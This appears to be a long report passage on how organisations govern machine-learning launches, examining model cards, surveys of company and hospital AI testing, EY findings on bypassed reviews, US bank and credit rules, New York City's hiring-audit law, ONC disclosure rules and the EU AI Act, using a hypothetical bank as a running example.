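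The more general objection is that a team that receives a finished card may approve it without considering the questions it covers. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that writing a card would make people think, but there is only modest evidence that it does. Bhat and colleagues asked 16 people with machine learning experience to improve a poor card for a model. Half used a tool called DocML, which displayed the standard sections beside their code, described what belonged in each, and warned them about empty ones. Three of those eight wrote about ethical considerations, compared with none of the other eight. If the tool made no difference and three of the 16 would have written about ethics anyway, all three would be in the tool's group about one time in ten.

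DocML did not make the model cards more accurate. The researchers had planted three mismatches between the card and the code, which gave each group 24 chances to correct one. The people with DocML corrected nine and the others corrected ten. Each session lasted about an hour, so the study can't show what would happen after a team had used the tool for months.

Winecoff and Bogen describe an earlier study in which practitioners who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without being asked. Those without it often recognised the same concerns once a researcher raised them. Both groups struggled to say what they would do next. A reviewer who asks good questions might therefore achieve as much as documentation does.

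Automating model cards would reduce reflection only if staff currently reflect while writing them. If Calder's staff paste in text from an old card, a generated card would probably be more accurate, and no reflection would be lost. If they argue about what to write, the bank would lose a valuable discussion. Automation might also save little time. At the 40 minutes per card that Liang and colleagues recorded, cards for 60 models would take 40 hours, compared with the 1,090 hours that Calder spends on reviews in the earlier example. The 40 hours cover only writing up existing information, but the bank would still have to run any missing fairness test even if the text were generated.

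A completeness check is also almost useless when documentation is written automatically, because a language model can fill in every field. Mamirov and colleagues built a system in which three language models vote on whether a model's public documentation covers each topic, and it assessed 50 models for less than $3. A company could use one language model to write its model cards and others to grade them, without any employee reading the cards.

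Calder could divide the work instead. The release system would fill in the version, the data and the test results, which it can copy more reliably than a tired data scientist. The product manager would write the intended uses, and whoever chose the cut-off would explain it. The validator could then spend her time on their few paragraphs and ask them about anything that looked wrong.

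## What surveys of companies report

Interviews and model cards can show how a launch gate works, but finding out how many companies have one takes a survey. Deng and colleagues found far fewer surveys than interview studies. Most of those surveys were probably small, because the standard deviation of their sample sizes, 354 respondents, suggests that a few large ones raise the average. Bigger surveys by a US government office, universities and consulting firms find that most large organisations have an AI policy and that many test at least some of their models. Their published results don't show how often a failed check delays a launch.

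### Hospitals that test their models

The best figures are for US hospitals. The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals about their computer systems, and the chief information officer usually replies. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses 2,547 replies from 2023 (a 58% response rate) and 2,253 from 2024 (51%). Chang and colleagues work for the federal health technology office that funds the survey. The share of hospitals using predictive AI within their electronic patient records rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. The table covers the hospitals that use it.

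| What the hospital tested | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| At least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

The result depends heavily on which row someone quotes. Paige Nong and colleagues at the University of Minnesota reported that 61% of hospitals tested their models for accuracy and only 44% for bias. They used the same 2023 survey, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Their figures are close to the shares of hospitals that tested all or most of their models, so they probably did not count hospitals that tested only a few. A writer could therefore report that either 44% or 73% of hospitals tested for bias in 2023.

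The response rate fell between the two years, so part of the improvement could come from hospitals with weak testing no longer replying, but this is unlikely to explain all of it. At the 2023 response rate, 58 of every 100 hospitals that use these models would have replied, and about 26 of those would have tested all or most models for bias. If seven of the other 32 had then stopped replying and nothing else had changed, the share would have risen from 44% to about 50%, below the reported 57%.

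Many respondents didn't know whether their hospital tested for bias, which is a more serious problem. In 2024, 21% could not say, while only about 5% said it did not. The chief information officer may be the wrong person to ask, because just 41% of hospitals made IT staff responsible for evaluating these models. Two-thirds gave the job to a committee or task force for predictive AI, sometimes alongside other groups. Chang and colleagues do not report whether those committees could stop a launch, or whether hospitals tested the models before launch.

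Hospitals that were large or belonged to a group were more likely to test. Nong and colleagues also found more testing at hospitals with more money and technical expertise. This is worrying because a small hospital that buys a model off the shelf especially needs to test it locally. The supplier may have trained the model on very different patients.

### Scores for whole companies

Surveys of companies cover more industries but give less detail about individual checks. For *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024), Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, from Stanford University and the consulting firm Accenture, surveyed senior executives at 1,000 organisations in February and March 2024. An outside firm recruited the executives through channels such as LinkedIn and rewarded them for taking part. The paper gives no response rate.

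Reuel and colleagues left out companies with annual revenue below about $500 million and companies that neither named an AI risk nor expected any regulation. These exclusions make sense for a study of how companies manage AI risks, but they remove many of the firms least likely to have a launch gate, and they would have ruled out Calder's 20-person supplier.

One question came close to asking about gates. Companies chose among five descriptions of how they reduce risks while developing AI, and the top two included "clear stage gates", or checkpoints between stages of development. But both also included a comprehensive set of safeguards, testing procedures and reviews by people from several disciplines, so a bank with one strict validator and a compulsory fairness test would have had no accurate answer. The researchers turned the answers into a score and did not publish the share of companies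 that chose each description.

Each company received two scores out of 100. The organisational score covers matters such as policies, training and support from leaders, and 9% of companies reached the top level. The operational score covers specific safeguards, such as comparing a model's performance across demographic groups, and only 0.8% reached the top level. No company reached the top level on both. The average operational score was about 35, so the average company required, for all relevant systems, roughly a third of the safeguards it was asked about.

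Reuel and colleagues interpret the difference between 9% and 0.8% as a gap between planning and execution. That may be right, but their scoring also contributes to the difference. A company still rolling out a risk management framework could get 75 points for it on the organisational scale, but a company still rolling out a bias test got zero on the operational scale, the same as one that had never considered such a test.

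In another respect, the operational score is too generous. Executives answered questions about a safeguard only if they had said the related risk was relevant to their company, and only 29% chose discrimination and fairness. A company could therefore get a good score without having thought about fairness.

The study also reports that companies expecting more regulation had lower scores, but this may be backwards. The questionnaire numbered the answers from 1, for companies already subject to AI regulation, to 4, for those expecting none, with 5 for "unsure". If the researchers used these numbers unchanged, their negative result means that scores fell by about two points for each step up this scale.

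The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes a survey conducted with the consulting firm McKinsey. The average company scored 2.3 out of 4 for responsible AI in 2025, up from 2.0 in 2024. Even at level 1, a company has developed some basic practices; at level 2 it is still integrating its practices, and at level 3 it has all the necessary ones in place. The share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%, according to HaystackID's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*.

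In the same survey, the share of companies that rated their response to AI incidents "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%, but chance could easily explain the drop. Only 8% of organisations reported an incident, and State of AI's *AI Governance Has a Maturity Problem* puts the latest sample at about 500. About 40 organisations would therefore have rated their response, and a drop of ten percentage points is about four of them.

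### Policies and bypasses at large US companies

The main evidence on whether companies bypass their AI governance processes is a survey that EY (2026), one of the world's largest accounting firms, announced in September. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that it covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (EconoTimes) reports that 98% of them said their organisation had a formal AI governance policy, while 47% said it had bypassed its process for an urgent deployment. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) also gives the 47% figure.

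About 95 of the 202 people knew of a time their company had bypassed its process. Only about four of the 202 worked for a company with no policy, so at least 91 of the 95 worked for one that had a policy.

Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, adds that 92% of organisations that put deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and that the reviews changed decisions about deployment. Jackson and McLain (2026) present the survey in *AI governance has entered its next phase*, and both help lead EY's assurance work on AI. EY sells assurance, in which specialists examine a company's systems and controls, so a finding that reviews usually uncover problems is good for its business. The finding may still be true, and Duke's security review of Scout also found several faults.

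Both numbers are easy to misread, because a single bypass or a single problem is enough for a company to be counted. Suppose every company launches 20 AI systems and bypasses its process for 3% of them at random. About 46% of companies would then have at least one bypass, close to EY's 47%. The same figure could also come from companies that bypass the process constantly. Similarly, if each company had ten reviews and each review had a 22% chance of finding a problem, about 92% of companies would find at least one.

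The bypass figure could also be too low, since it includes only bypasses that respondents knew about and were willing to admit. Even a random sample of 202 respondents would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

Other surveys, with questions about individual systems, found less control. EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports that 52% of AI projects run by individual departments at technology companies had no formal approval or oversight. In a later EY survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, only 6% said their organisation could monitor most or all of its AI agents, detect problems and recover from them, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*. These surveys put different questions to different people, so their figures can't be subtracted from the 98%. But they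 are a good reason not to treat a policy as evidence that someone checks each system.

Grant Thornton, which also sells advice to companies, surveyed nearly 1,000 US business leaders in early 2026. Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* reports that 78% lacked full confidence that their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. A leader who was 90% sure of passing would presumably count among the 78%.

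### Why policies and bypasses coexist

Calder Bank could answer most of these surveys truthfully and still look much safer than it is. Suppose it launched 20 models last year. Twelve went through a full review, including the fairness test. Five received an urgent-need exception, and the teams responsible for the other three never told the reviewers about them. The reviewers delayed two launches and refused none.

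| Question | Calder's answer |
|---|---|
| Does the bank have a formal AI policy? | Yes |
| Does it test all or most of its models for bias? | Yes, 12 of 20 |
| Has it bypassed its review to launch something faster? | Depends on who answers |
| How many launches went ahead without a full review? | 8 of 20 |
| How many launches did reviewers delay or refuse? | 2 of 20 |

The chief executive might say that the bank had never bypassed its review, because the policy allows urgent exceptions and she has not heard about the other three models. A validator might count all eight models as bypasses. Both would be answering honestly, but if the survey doesn't define "bypass", the bank's classification will depend on who answers.

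The word "policy" is just as vague. Calder would have a policy if it required a fairness test before every launch, or if its website only promised to treat customers fairly. Reuel and colleagues reduced the ambiguity by listing principles, guidelines and policies as separate answers, but a policy can still be a document that nobody follows. Policies are also easy to adopt, so unsurprisingly nearly every large company has one. Decoupling would then produce the combination that EY found.

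Executives may also know little about the checks they describe, so they could be wrong about which ones their company has. EY (2025) asked 975 executives in 21 countries to match suitable controls to five AI risks, and only 12% got them right. Chief risk officers did no better, at 11%.

The choice of respondents may affect even simpler results, such as the share of companies that have integrated AI. In EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025), nearly three-quarters of top executives said their company had integrated AI into initiatives across the organisation. In an earlier EY survey, which also included operations directors and product heads, 49% of respondents said they had integrated AI or selectively introduced it into critical work. Frontier Enterprise's *90% of leaders eye agentic AI, only half understand the risks* suggests that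 executives and other managers may understand integration differently. The two surveys also asked different questions, so the type of respondent probably explains only part of the gap.

No one appears to have checked the answers in any of these surveys against release records. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that executives may give answers that make their company look good, and they tried to reduce this by keeping responses anonymous. Anonymity makes it easier for executives to admit that a check was bypassed, but they can't report bypasses they never heard about.

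Unchecked survey answers are also weak evidence that governance improves financial results. EY reported in 2025 that companies with real-time monitoring were 34% more likely to see improvements in revenue growth. An optimistic executive who describes both the monitoring and the growth may exaggerate both. Successful companies can also afford more monitoring.

### What practitioners say

Surveys of people who build models are less reassuring. In *Technical challenges and perception*, Oldfield (2023) repeated the 2019 fairness survey by Holstein and colleagues to see whether anything had improved by 2022. About 45% of respondents said they prioritised fairness, up from 21% in 2019, and 10% did not prioritise it at all, down from 36%. But only about 30% had measures for monitoring fairness, which Oldfield considers no better than before.

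These numbers are very uncertain because Oldfield advertised the survey to more than 2,000 people and received only 21 replies. Thirty per cent is about six people, and even if the 21 respondents had been a random sample, the true share could be from about 12% to 54%. Half of the respondents worked at companies with fewer than 250 employees, whereas many of the 2019 respondents worked at very large companies. Oldfield also ran no statistical tests, so the comparison can't establish that practitioners' priorities changed.

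The reasons people gave for not replying may be more useful than the percentages. Some practitioners told Oldfield that their company might disapprove if they answered, because the answers could make it look bad. Several of them were willing to answer similar questions in a more general survey about views of AI. People whose answers would reflect badly on their company therefore had an extra reason not to answer the fairness survey, which would make companies look better than they are. Executives could have the same worry.

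In more recent interviews by Boufaied and colleagues, many practitioners reported using no technique to promote fairness, which also suggests that formal policies have not reached many engineers. But many of those practitioners worked in Asia and Africa, while EY surveyed large American companies, so the difference may be due more to where people work than to how senior they are.

The studies also differ on delays. Only 13.4% of the executives in the study by Reuel and colleagues said their organisation saw responsible AI as slowing down innovation. That complaint came up more often in the interviews by Hadley and colleagues. Executives may not notice a two-week delay that makes a product team miss its launch date. A fairer comparison would require asking an executive and an engineer at the same company about the same launches, which none of these studies did.

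### A better question to ask

A good survey would ask about launches instead of policies: "Of the AI systems your organisation planned to launch in the past 12 months, how many did a failed check delay or stop?" It would also ask how many launches were planned and how many went ahead without a completed review. Calder would report 20 planned launches, two delayed or stopped by a failed check, and eight that went ahead without a completed review. These answers would distinguish Calder from a bank that had the same policy but reviewed every model.

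AI Data & Analytics Network's *The Global State Of Responsible AI In Enterprise 2025* (2025), a page promoting a free report, says that 74% of companies paused at least one AI project in the past year because of "unforeseen challenges". This is the closest published figure to a measure of how often safety checks stop projects, but it is weak evidence because "unforeseen challenges" could include running out of money as well as failing a fairness test. Some organisations, such as UW Health, could already report how many of their projects were paused because they failed a check.

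Researchers should put the question to whoever keeps the release records, perhaps the head of model validation at Calder. They could then pick three launches at random and ask to see the test results and approvals. More companies would refuse this than a ten-minute questionnaire, but 50 answers with evidence could be more useful than 1,000 without it.

Researchers could use randomised response to survey companies that won't show their records. Each executive privately tosses a coin. Anyone who gets heads answers "yes", and anyone who gets tails says truthfully whether the company launched a system without a required review last year. If 700 of 1,000 executives answer "yes", about 500 did so because the coin came up heads. The other 200 were among the roughly 500 who got tails, so about 40% of companies had skipped a review. No single "yes" exposes a company, because it could have come from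 the coin. The method needs a larger sample than asking directly, and it still depends on executives knowing what happened.

Even an accurate count of delays would miss the models that teams fixed before the review, so researchers should also ask how many models changed because of a check. If Calder delayed two launches and its teams repaired six other models to prepare for the review, a count of delays would include only two of the eight models the review affected.

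## What happens when law requires a check

Companies can make exceptions to their own AI policies when a launch date gets close, but they have less freedom to make exceptions to a law. However, the rules that apply to machine learning require very different things, and several let a company launch a system that did badly in the required test.

| Rule | What it asks for | Who checks | Can a system that does badly still launch? | Position in early December 2026 |
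|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance on bank models | Independent testing, usually before first use | Bank examiners | Yes, unless launching it would be unsafe or break a law | Supervisors rewrote it in April 2026 |
| US rules on refusing credit | Specific reasons for each refused applicant | Regulators, and applicants who sue | Not lawfully, if the lender cannot give the reasons | In force |
| New York City's hiring law | A yearly bias audit and a public summary | A city agency, mostly after complaints | Yes | In force |
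| US rule on health software | 31 facts about each predictive tool | A federal certification programme | Yes | In force until about 27 December |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Tests, records and human oversight | National authorities | Not lawfully, if it fails the act's requirements | Original start date was 2 August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay |

### What bank supervisors expect

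From 2011 to April 2026, US banks managed their models under guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the OCC developed it together, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC.

SR 11-7 called for each bank to keep an inventory of its models. At Calder, this would stop staff from forgetting about a car-loan model after the person who built it left. People who had not developed the model would validate it by examining its design and data and comparing its forecasts with what borrowers did. The bank would monitor the model after launch and review it at least once a year. The guidance also recommended giving staff who control model risk the authority to restrict a model's use, a form of stopping power.

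Although this guidance was not a law, it had influence because examiners inspect banks regularly and could criticise one that ignored it. Banks seem to have taken it seriously, judging by the compulsory model reviews that finance staff described to Hadley and colleagues and to Bhatt and colleagues. But a bank that misjudges defaults loses its own money, so it would probably test its credit models even if no examiner asked.

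That motive is weaker for a fairness check. The new Federal Reserve guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Calder could therefore validate its loan model thoroughly without checking whether it treated women fairly, as long as nobody expected unfairness to cost the bank money.

The 2026 guidance replaced SR 11-7 entirely. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old version. The agencies still describe inventories, validation and monitoring as good or common practice, but they dropped the yearly review and the advice about authority to restrict a model. They also say the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises its risk staff.

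A bank can now do much less for models it considers immaterial. It judges materiality by a model's purpose and exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. If Calder used a model for only 300 small loans a year, it might just list the model and watch for changes, even though each decision could matter a great deal to the applicant.

Calder's letter-writing language model falls outside the guidance because the agencies excluded generative AI. The agencies still expect a bank's own risk management to cover such tools, and they planned to ask banks how they use AI. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (July 2026) described that request as still to come.

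The change makes it possible to test how much the old guidance mattered. If banks validate fewer models before launch in 2027 than they did in 2025, examiners' expectations were probably responsible for some of the earlier checks. If the number holds steady, habit or self-interest may be enough to keep banks validating models.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Calder has less freedom over its refusal letters. Under Regulation B, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, it must give the main specific reasons or explain how to request them. It can't simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

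For Maria, whose predicted chance of default was 24%, Calder could list her recent overdrafts and her income. A letter saying only that her risk was above 15% would break the rule. The CFPB enforces the rule at banks of Calder's size, and an applicant can sue for losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

The regulation has much the same effect as requiring a test before launch, though it doesn't mention one. If Calder can't work out why its model refuses people, it can't lawfully use the model to refuse even the first applicant. A compliance officer can therefore demand a check that the model's decisions can be explained, without persuading anyone that explanations are valuable in general.

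A lender can satisfy the rule with a few standard phrases. A regulator can't tell from the letter alone whether those phrases describe what the model did, so someone would have to compare the letter with the model.

### A compulsory audit with no pass mark

New York City began enforcing *Local Law 144 of 2021* on 5 July 2023. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains the law's requirements in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An employer may not use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

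The auditor must be independent and report an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, this is the same calculation as Calder's four-fifths test. For a tool that scores them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. If the tool scored 100 men and 100 women at Calder's New York branches, and 56 men and 44 women were above the median, the women's ratio would be 44 divided by 56, or 0.79.

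Calder could publish that figure and go on using the tool. The law requires the review, but it sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to fix a tool that does badly. Other discrimination laws still apply.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether employers published their audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for information from 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Only 11 had published both.

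Even 5% may be too high, because the researchers chose the 391 employers at random from a list of 511 that included those they already knew had published an audit. Most employers on the list had hired recent Cornell University graduates, so the result may not apply to warehouses or restaurants.

### Why nobody can interpret an employer's silence

Wright and colleagues show that the other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no public audit might not use a hiring tool, might not know about the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have paid for an audit and decided not to publish it. Or it might have decided that the law doesn't apply to its tool, a decision over which employers have broad discretion.

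The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If Calder hired tellers by giving the tool's score 40% of the weight, the interview 35% and past experience 25%, the law would apply. If the bank then cut the score to 37% and raised the interview to 38%, the law would no longer apply, though few applicants would notice any difference and none could see the weights.

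Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". They could not tell what share of the employers covered by the law had published audits as required, because nobody knows how many employers use a tool that the law covers. If the law covered only the 18 employers that published audits, all of them met that requirement, but if it covered 180, 90% failed to publish.

They also arranged for Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, to email the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. The law clearly changed what this company did, but someone counting published audits could not tell it apart from a company that ignored the law.

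### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, posted by 31 organisations, some of which sold the tools. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits.

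The 53% figure can't be compared directly with the earlier study's finding that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, because an audit with 20 ratios counts toward the 53% if just one is low. Both studies also depend on what employers chose to publish, and several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and kept it private. In interviews, people in the audit industry said that many hiring tools, possibly most, would fail the four-fifths test.

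Missing data make even the published ratios doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the tool had evaluated some applicants whose race or sex the auditor did not know. The law lets auditors leave those people out of the ratios, provided they report how many there were. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.90. But if the tool also rejected 20 women who did not give their sex, the true rate for women is 45 out of 120 and the ratio is 0.75.

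Gerchick and colleagues calculated this kind of worst case for each ratio where they knew how many applicants were missing, and 70% of those ratios could have fallen below 0.8. The missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%.

Readers could learn almost nothing about the tool from some audits. The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and at least one audit used randomly generated scores. Employers can also combine their data with data from other companies that use the same tool, so an audit on Calder's website might contain very little information about Calder's own applicants.

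Compliance with the yearly requirement is equally hard to judge from outside. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Where a follow-up is missing, the employer may have broken the law or stopped using the tool.

### Whether the city checked

A regulator could resolve some of this by asking employers what they use. New York City relied mainly on complaints, even though few job seekers could know whether a tool had rejected them. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called the enforcement "ineffective". Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools never reached the department.

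The department had also reviewed the audits that 32 companies had published and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations and said it would ask employers for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The law was still in effect in August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt (2026) described it alongside a newer Illinois law that bans discriminatory uses of AI in employment and requires employers to give notice.

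An employer can be fined up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $547,500 a year for a single continuing one. But if it expects nobody to investigate, it may worry more that a published ratio of 0.7 will be used against it in a discrimination lawsuit. Wright and colleagues suggest that a company's lawyers may judge it less risky to break the publication rule than to give someone evidence to sue with.

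*Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) describes other difficulties reported by 16 experts and practitioners, many of them auditors. Several needed data from the company that sold the tool, but the law places no duty on sellers. One said a client that had no data on applicants' sex assumed that half were women. Other clients argued that their tools could not be biased because they didn't collect data on ethnicity or gender.

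The audits did have some wider benefits. Several participants said the law had encouraged companies to adopt broader responsible AI practices, and one said the audits gave a client's staff a shared document about its AI system. Some of these participants earn more from that broader work than from the audits, so they have a reason to see that work as a success. Still, their accounts suggest that a weak audit can help an employee who was already trying to start a discussion.

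### Facts about hospital software

The federal rule on health software puts the duty on the supplier. JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework* reports that ONC (2024), the US health technology office whose staff analysed the hospital surveys, created the rule and that suppliers had to comply from 31 December 2024.

The rule applies to suppliers of certified patient-record software that includes a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these suppliers must make 31 facts about the tool available to users. These include who paid for the tool, which patients it suits, what data it learned from and how well it works. Suppliers must also manage the tool's risks. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some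 Medicare programmes, so suppliers have a strong commercial reason to keep their certification.

The rule requires much of what a good model card contains, but it sets no minimum performance standard. A supplier could disclose that its tool misses half of all sepsis cases and still sell it. The hospital would have to read that figure and decide what to do.

In December 2025, ONC proposed ending the disclosure requirement. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The final rule came out in October 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes it as much less sweeping than the proposal. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026)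 reports that it still ended the requirement.

The repeal isn't in force yet. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) takes effect 60 days after its publication date of 28 October, or about 27 December. Some parts take effect on 1 January 2027.

ONC may be right that the disclosures did little for patients, but the requirement had applied for less than a year when the office proposed to end it. Clinical utility is also a narrow test, because a review board choosing between two tools might find the 31 facts very useful even though a doctor treating a patient with sepsis has no time to read them. A large hospital group may be able to get the same facts by requiring them in its contracts, but a small hospital has less bargaining power and is already less likely to test its models.

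### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act is the closest thing to a launch gate required by law. If Calder opened a lending business in Ireland, its loan model would count as high-risk, because the act's list of high-risk uses includes judging whether a person is creditworthy. The list excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed. Before the system goes on the market or into use, the provider must manage its risks, examine its data for possible bias, write technical documentation and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must also keep records of its operation and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Calder would be both the provider of its model and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. As the deployer, it would have to monitor the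 model, assign competent people to oversee it, and assess its effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it.

The provider of a credit model, not an outside auditor, assesses whether the system meets these requirements. National authorities can investigate later, and breaches of these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The act gives companies less room to stay silent than New York's law does. A provider can argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk, but it must write down its reasons and show them to the authorities if they ask. It can't use this exemption for a system that profiles people, as a credit model does.

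Under the original timetable, these duties would have applied to credit models from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A company should check the latest version of the act before relying on either date.

### Whether companies act before a law binds them

Deng and colleagues advise policymakers to use the "signaling power" of expected regulation to encourage companies to prepare. The start-up that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied built its recording system to prepare for EU duties that did not yet apply to its products. However, it had an AI governance officer who was keen to do the work, and few start-ups of that size have one.

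Bias testing of models at US hospitals rose between 2023 and 2024, before suppliers had to disclose anything, though ONC had proposed its disclosure rule in April 2023. In May 2024, another federal rule gave hospitals that receive federal money a year to start looking for discrimination in such tools. The timing is consistent with hospitals preparing for the rules, but they were also gaining experience with the models and might have tested more of them anyway.

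New York's experience is less encouraging. The city passed its law in 2021 and delayed it twice, so employers had well over a year to prepare. About a month after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had found audits from only 14 employers and five from companies that sell the tools.

Groves and colleagues found that other companies, which sold hiring tools, had used the time to lobby for narrower definitions in the law. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the phrase "substantially assist", warning that it would let employers exempt themselves. Industry wanted to keep the phrase, and the city did. Companies that expect a law can therefore spend money on narrowing it as well as on running the checks.

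Postponing a law weakens the incentive to prepare. In the earlier example, Calder's review was worth its cost to the bank only if more than 60% of failures led to a fine. A manager might be certain that the authorities will fine every failure once a law applies, but think there is only a 50% chance that it will apply in time. That puts the chance of a fine at 50%, so the review is no longer worth its cost. The calculation changes if the check takes a year to build, because a bank that waits until it is certain the law will apply may then miss the deadline.

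### Whether vague duties produce paperwork

A company that wants to prepare for a vague law may not know what to build. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, argue that lawmakers ask for accuracy, privacy, openness and freedom from bias without saying which matters more when they conflict. They say the EU act sets neither minimum requirements nor priorities. Regulators can criticise almost any system afterwards, because improving it in one respect often makes it worse in another. Bambauer and Zarsky predict that such rules will either turn into box-ticking or leave companies guessing what a regulator will object to.

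One of their examples is a lender that the White House criticised in a 2022 document because its system charged graduates of a historically Black university more to refinance a student loan. The criticism was based on a study of three fictional applicants who were identical except for their university. Bambauer and Zarsky ask whether the accusation of bias would hold if graduates of a mostly white university with similar career prospects had received the same rate. They also ask how much accuracy a lender should give up to remove the difference, and the White House document doesn't address either question.

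Calder faces the same problem with the model that failed the four-fifths test but approved equal shares of the men and women who would repay. A duty to avoid bias does not settle which result counts. Bambauer and Zarsky suggest that where the law sets no priority, a system should count as "fair enough" if its developers made the trade-off deliberately and carefully. Calder would then have to record why it chose one measure over the other, giving a reviewer something to question. But a bank could write a thoughtful justification for whichever measure its model happened to pass.

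Experience under the other regimes only partly supports their prediction. New York specified its calculation precisely, but many of the audits were still poor. The law's vagueness about which tools it covered did more damage than any vagueness about the measure. The old bank guidance set no pass marks, yet the banks in the interviews had reviewers who could refuse a model. They also had regular visits from examiners and a financial interest in accurate forecasts, so vagueness may do less harm when somebody knowledgeable reads the documents and can ask for more.

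The same law can lead one company to produce both useful work, like the start-up's recording system, and paperwork, like its diagrams. To meet a duty to examine data for bias, Calder might write a paragraph saying it had considered the matter, or it might report approval rates for women under 35. The bank is more likely to report the rates if it expects the authority to ask for them.

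## What experiments show about the checks

Even if Calder Bank runs every check the law requires, those checks may do no good. A check is useful only if it changes what the bank's staff notice and do, and those changes prevent harm after launch. Researchers have run some experiments on what staff notice and do, but Deng and colleagues counted only two controlled experiments among the 161 studies they reviewed. None of the experiments below followed a product after launch.

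### Spotting faults with an explanation tool

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether explanation tools help data scientists find faults. They altered 1994 US census data to mimic common mistakes, then trained models on it to predict who earned more than $50,000. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, the average age, as an engineer might when filling in missing values. Calder's data scientists did much the same with their missing transaction scores.

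Eleven people at a large technology company then explored a model, five using SHAP and six using a generalised additive model (GAM), which is simple enough that the effect of each input can be charted separately. Four of the 11 questioned the spike at age 38. Three noticed that two columns held the same information about education, three questioned the arbitrary bands for working hours, and one noticed that three job categories were really the same. In total, they made 11 catches out of a possible 44, or 25%, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a catch.

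The participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One noticed the spike, admitted not knowing the reason for it, and decided it "makes sense" because the chart showed it.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and randomly gave about half of them nonsensical explanations, in which the names on the charts were rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. People who saw these charts had less confidence in the model, but they rated it about as ready to deploy as the others did. A sample of this size would probably have revealed a moderate difference. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment, and those with more machine learning experience tended to be more cautious.

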